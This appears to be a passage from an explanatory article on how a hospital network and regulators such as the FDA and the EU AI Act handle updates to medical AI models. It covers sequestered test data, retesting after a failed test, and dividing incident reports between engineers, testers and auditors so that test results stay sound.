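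The FDA wants test data to stay *sequestered*, or out of developers' reach, during retraining as well as collection. If a company will test on the same data more than once, its plan should explain how it will keep developers from learning too much about that data.

Each new version should be tested against both the original product and the last modified version. In one hypothetical example, a company wants to reduce false alarms from a patient monitor. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. Lonkar's rule also combines a primary measure with a protected measure in this way.

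A model can pass both comparisons at every update and still lose all its earlier gains. If the plan allows a loss of two points in each comparison, a model that has improved from flagging 80% of urgent scans to 88% could fall to 78% over five updates. An appendix to the guidance includes a question about how companies will compare a new version with "previously validated versions", and a company could prevent this decline by including the best of these in the comparison.

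US medical device law provides another fixed reference. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are as safe and effective as an existing device. If that existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A modified version can be used as the comparison for later devices only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application. A series of updates tested only by the company therefore can't lower the standard for the next device.

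The plan also fixes the method for determining the correct answers used in scoring. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to change that method. The company would need a new application, even though the plan included the update.

### Testing again after a failure

If an update fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, FDA expects the company to record the failure and not release the update. But the company may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to "specific aspects" of the plan.

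This allowance is reasonable for some failures. A test computer may have loaded half the images upside down, for example, in which case the score reveals nothing about the candidate. The difficulty is that people look much harder for such a fault after a failure than after a pass. Suppose a candidate with no real gain has a 5% chance of passing. If the network finds an excuse for half of its failures and allows one retest on fresh scans, the chance of passing rises to

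$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \approx 7.4\%.$$

The chance is 9.8% if it finds an excuse every time, but would stay at 5% if it discarded faulty tests regardless of their result.

The network can keep the allowance without this bias by checking for technical faults before anyone sees the scores. It lists the faults that would invalidate a test, such as missing scans, unreadable files or the wrong model version, and someone who doesn't know the result looks for them. If someone finds a fault only after the scores are out, the holder of the audit data should decide whether to discard the test. An unusually difficult sample of patients is not a valid reason to discard a test, because the test's error rate already allows for chance.

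The cause of the fault also determines which scans to use for the retest. If the computer loaded the images wrongly, the network can rerun the same frozen candidate on the same scans. If engineers have changed the candidate or learned anything about the scans, the network needs new scans. The FDA's text on retesting doesn't make this distinction, so a company should write it into its plan.

### The EU's AI Act

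The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these ideas law. An amending law has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The following provisions are from the 2024 text.

The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before release. It uses "validation data" to mean data for tuning, as many machine-learning papers do. Testing data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act doesn't limit how often a company may reuse testing data or specify who may see detailed results, so FDA's controls are more specific on both points.

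The Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to address feedback loops. IMDRF's draft contains much the same provision, but as a request. Blind rereading of a random sample of scans would help the hospital network address these loops.

The Act also has a counterpart to FDA's change plans. A major change to a high-risk system normally requires a new compliance assessment. If the system continues to learn, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as major. The documentation must explain how the system will continue to comply, but the Act doesn't prescribe a comparison with the original version or a rule for failed tests.

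Developers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for some very widespread or disruptive incidents. For medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, the duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers must also investigate the incident, and they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The hospital network would be wise to keep an exact copy of the failed version in any case, because a hurried repair could destroy evidence of the cause.

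Neither the Act nor FDA's guidance specifies which incident reports engineers may use for a repair and which the network should save for testing that repair.

### Dividing 40 incident reports

Suppose that over three months staff report 40 urgent scans that the model failed to flag. Investigators who don't build the model sort the reports into ten families of related failures. One family might be small collapsed lungs on images from portable scanners, and another might be misplaced feeding tubes. For simplicity, each family has four reports. The network then assigns whole families at random:

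| Purpose | Families | Reports | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the model | 5 | 20 | Engineers |
| Promotion testing | 3 | 12 | Promotion testers |
| Audit | 2 | 8 | Auditors |

The investigators see all 40 scans. The network also has to remove the 20 held-back scans, and any others from the same patients, from the adaptation stream. Otherwise the next training run could include them automatically.

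Assigning reports by family keeps related failures together. If the network assigned each report by coin toss, seven out of eight held-back reports would have a relative among the reports the engineers were working on. A candidate could then pass by learning the quirks of one faulty scanner. Investigators should merge two families if they suspect a common cause, because a mistaken merger only reduces the number of families, which is less harmful than the leakage from a mistaken split.

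Suppose the engineers add the four feeding-tube scans to the training data, and the new candidate flags all four. It may have learned to recognise misplaced tubes, or it may have memorised the four images, so the engineers can't tell from this result whether the repair works. The check is still worth running, because a candidate that misses even these scans needs more work.

Reports that the engineers never saw have a different problem. Every one describes a scan that the incumbent missed, so any version that behaves differently will look better on them. Suppose the incumbent flags 80% of urgent scans and misses 20%. An equally good candidate disagrees with it on 10% of urgent scans, flagging half of those and missing the other half. The candidate therefore catches a quarter of the incumbent's misses, or three of the 12 reports in the promotion test, without being any better overall. The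 FDA similarly advises against adding cases to a study based on how the software performed on them.

To test the feeding-tube repair, the network should gather fresh scans of misplaced tubes from validation patients, including ones that the incumbent flagged. If the new version corrects the incumbent's errors on 35% of these scans and introduces errors on another 5%, about 25 scans would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. The new version must also pass the ordinary promotion test, in case the repair has made it worse at something else.

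The held-back families test whether the repair helps with failures that the engineers weren't shown. Suppose the candidate flags all 12 scans in the three promotion families. If the 12 results were independent, the network could be 95% confident that the candidate corrects at least 78% of such failures. But scans in a family tend to succeed or fail together, so the network may have only three independent results, which would reduce the lower limit to 37%. An equally good but different version would catch about a quarter of these failures, which is not far below that limit.

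### Whether withholding reports delays repairs

Holding back families of failures may harm patients, because engineers can't fix what they aren't told about. If each family keeps producing four failures every three months, holding back three families for one month allows about four more failures that a prompt repair might have prevented. Holding back the two audit families for six months allows about 16.

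The network can prevent many of these without retraining the model. It should tell doctors, managers and any relevant regulators about all 40 reports at once. Radiologists can read every portable scan promptly, regardless of the model's output, or the network can restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. FDA asks companies whether they have criteria for returning to a previous version. *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators, also calls for ways to detect, reverse or stop a change that doesn't meet its performance criteria.

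Dangerous failures should also be exempt from the random draw. If the model misses large collapsed lungs, the engineers should get every report immediately, and the network can test the repair on fresh scans of the same condition. The network needs to define "dangerous" beforehand, or people will be tempted to apply the word to any failure they want to fix. Exempting dangerous failures will leave milder families than average for testing, so success on them is weaker evidence about severe failures.

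The delay can be short for the remaining families. After each promotion decision, the network can give the engineers the families it used for that test and draw new ones from later reports. The audit families are a bigger problem because the network keeps them longer. If they continue to cause harm, the auditors should release them and rely on fresh scans from audit patients.

Giving the engineers all 40 reports might also delay a real repair. If the next version flags all 40 only because it trained on them, the network may declare the problem solved and end the extra checks that were protecting patients. It would not discover that the repair had failed until the next set of reports arrived.
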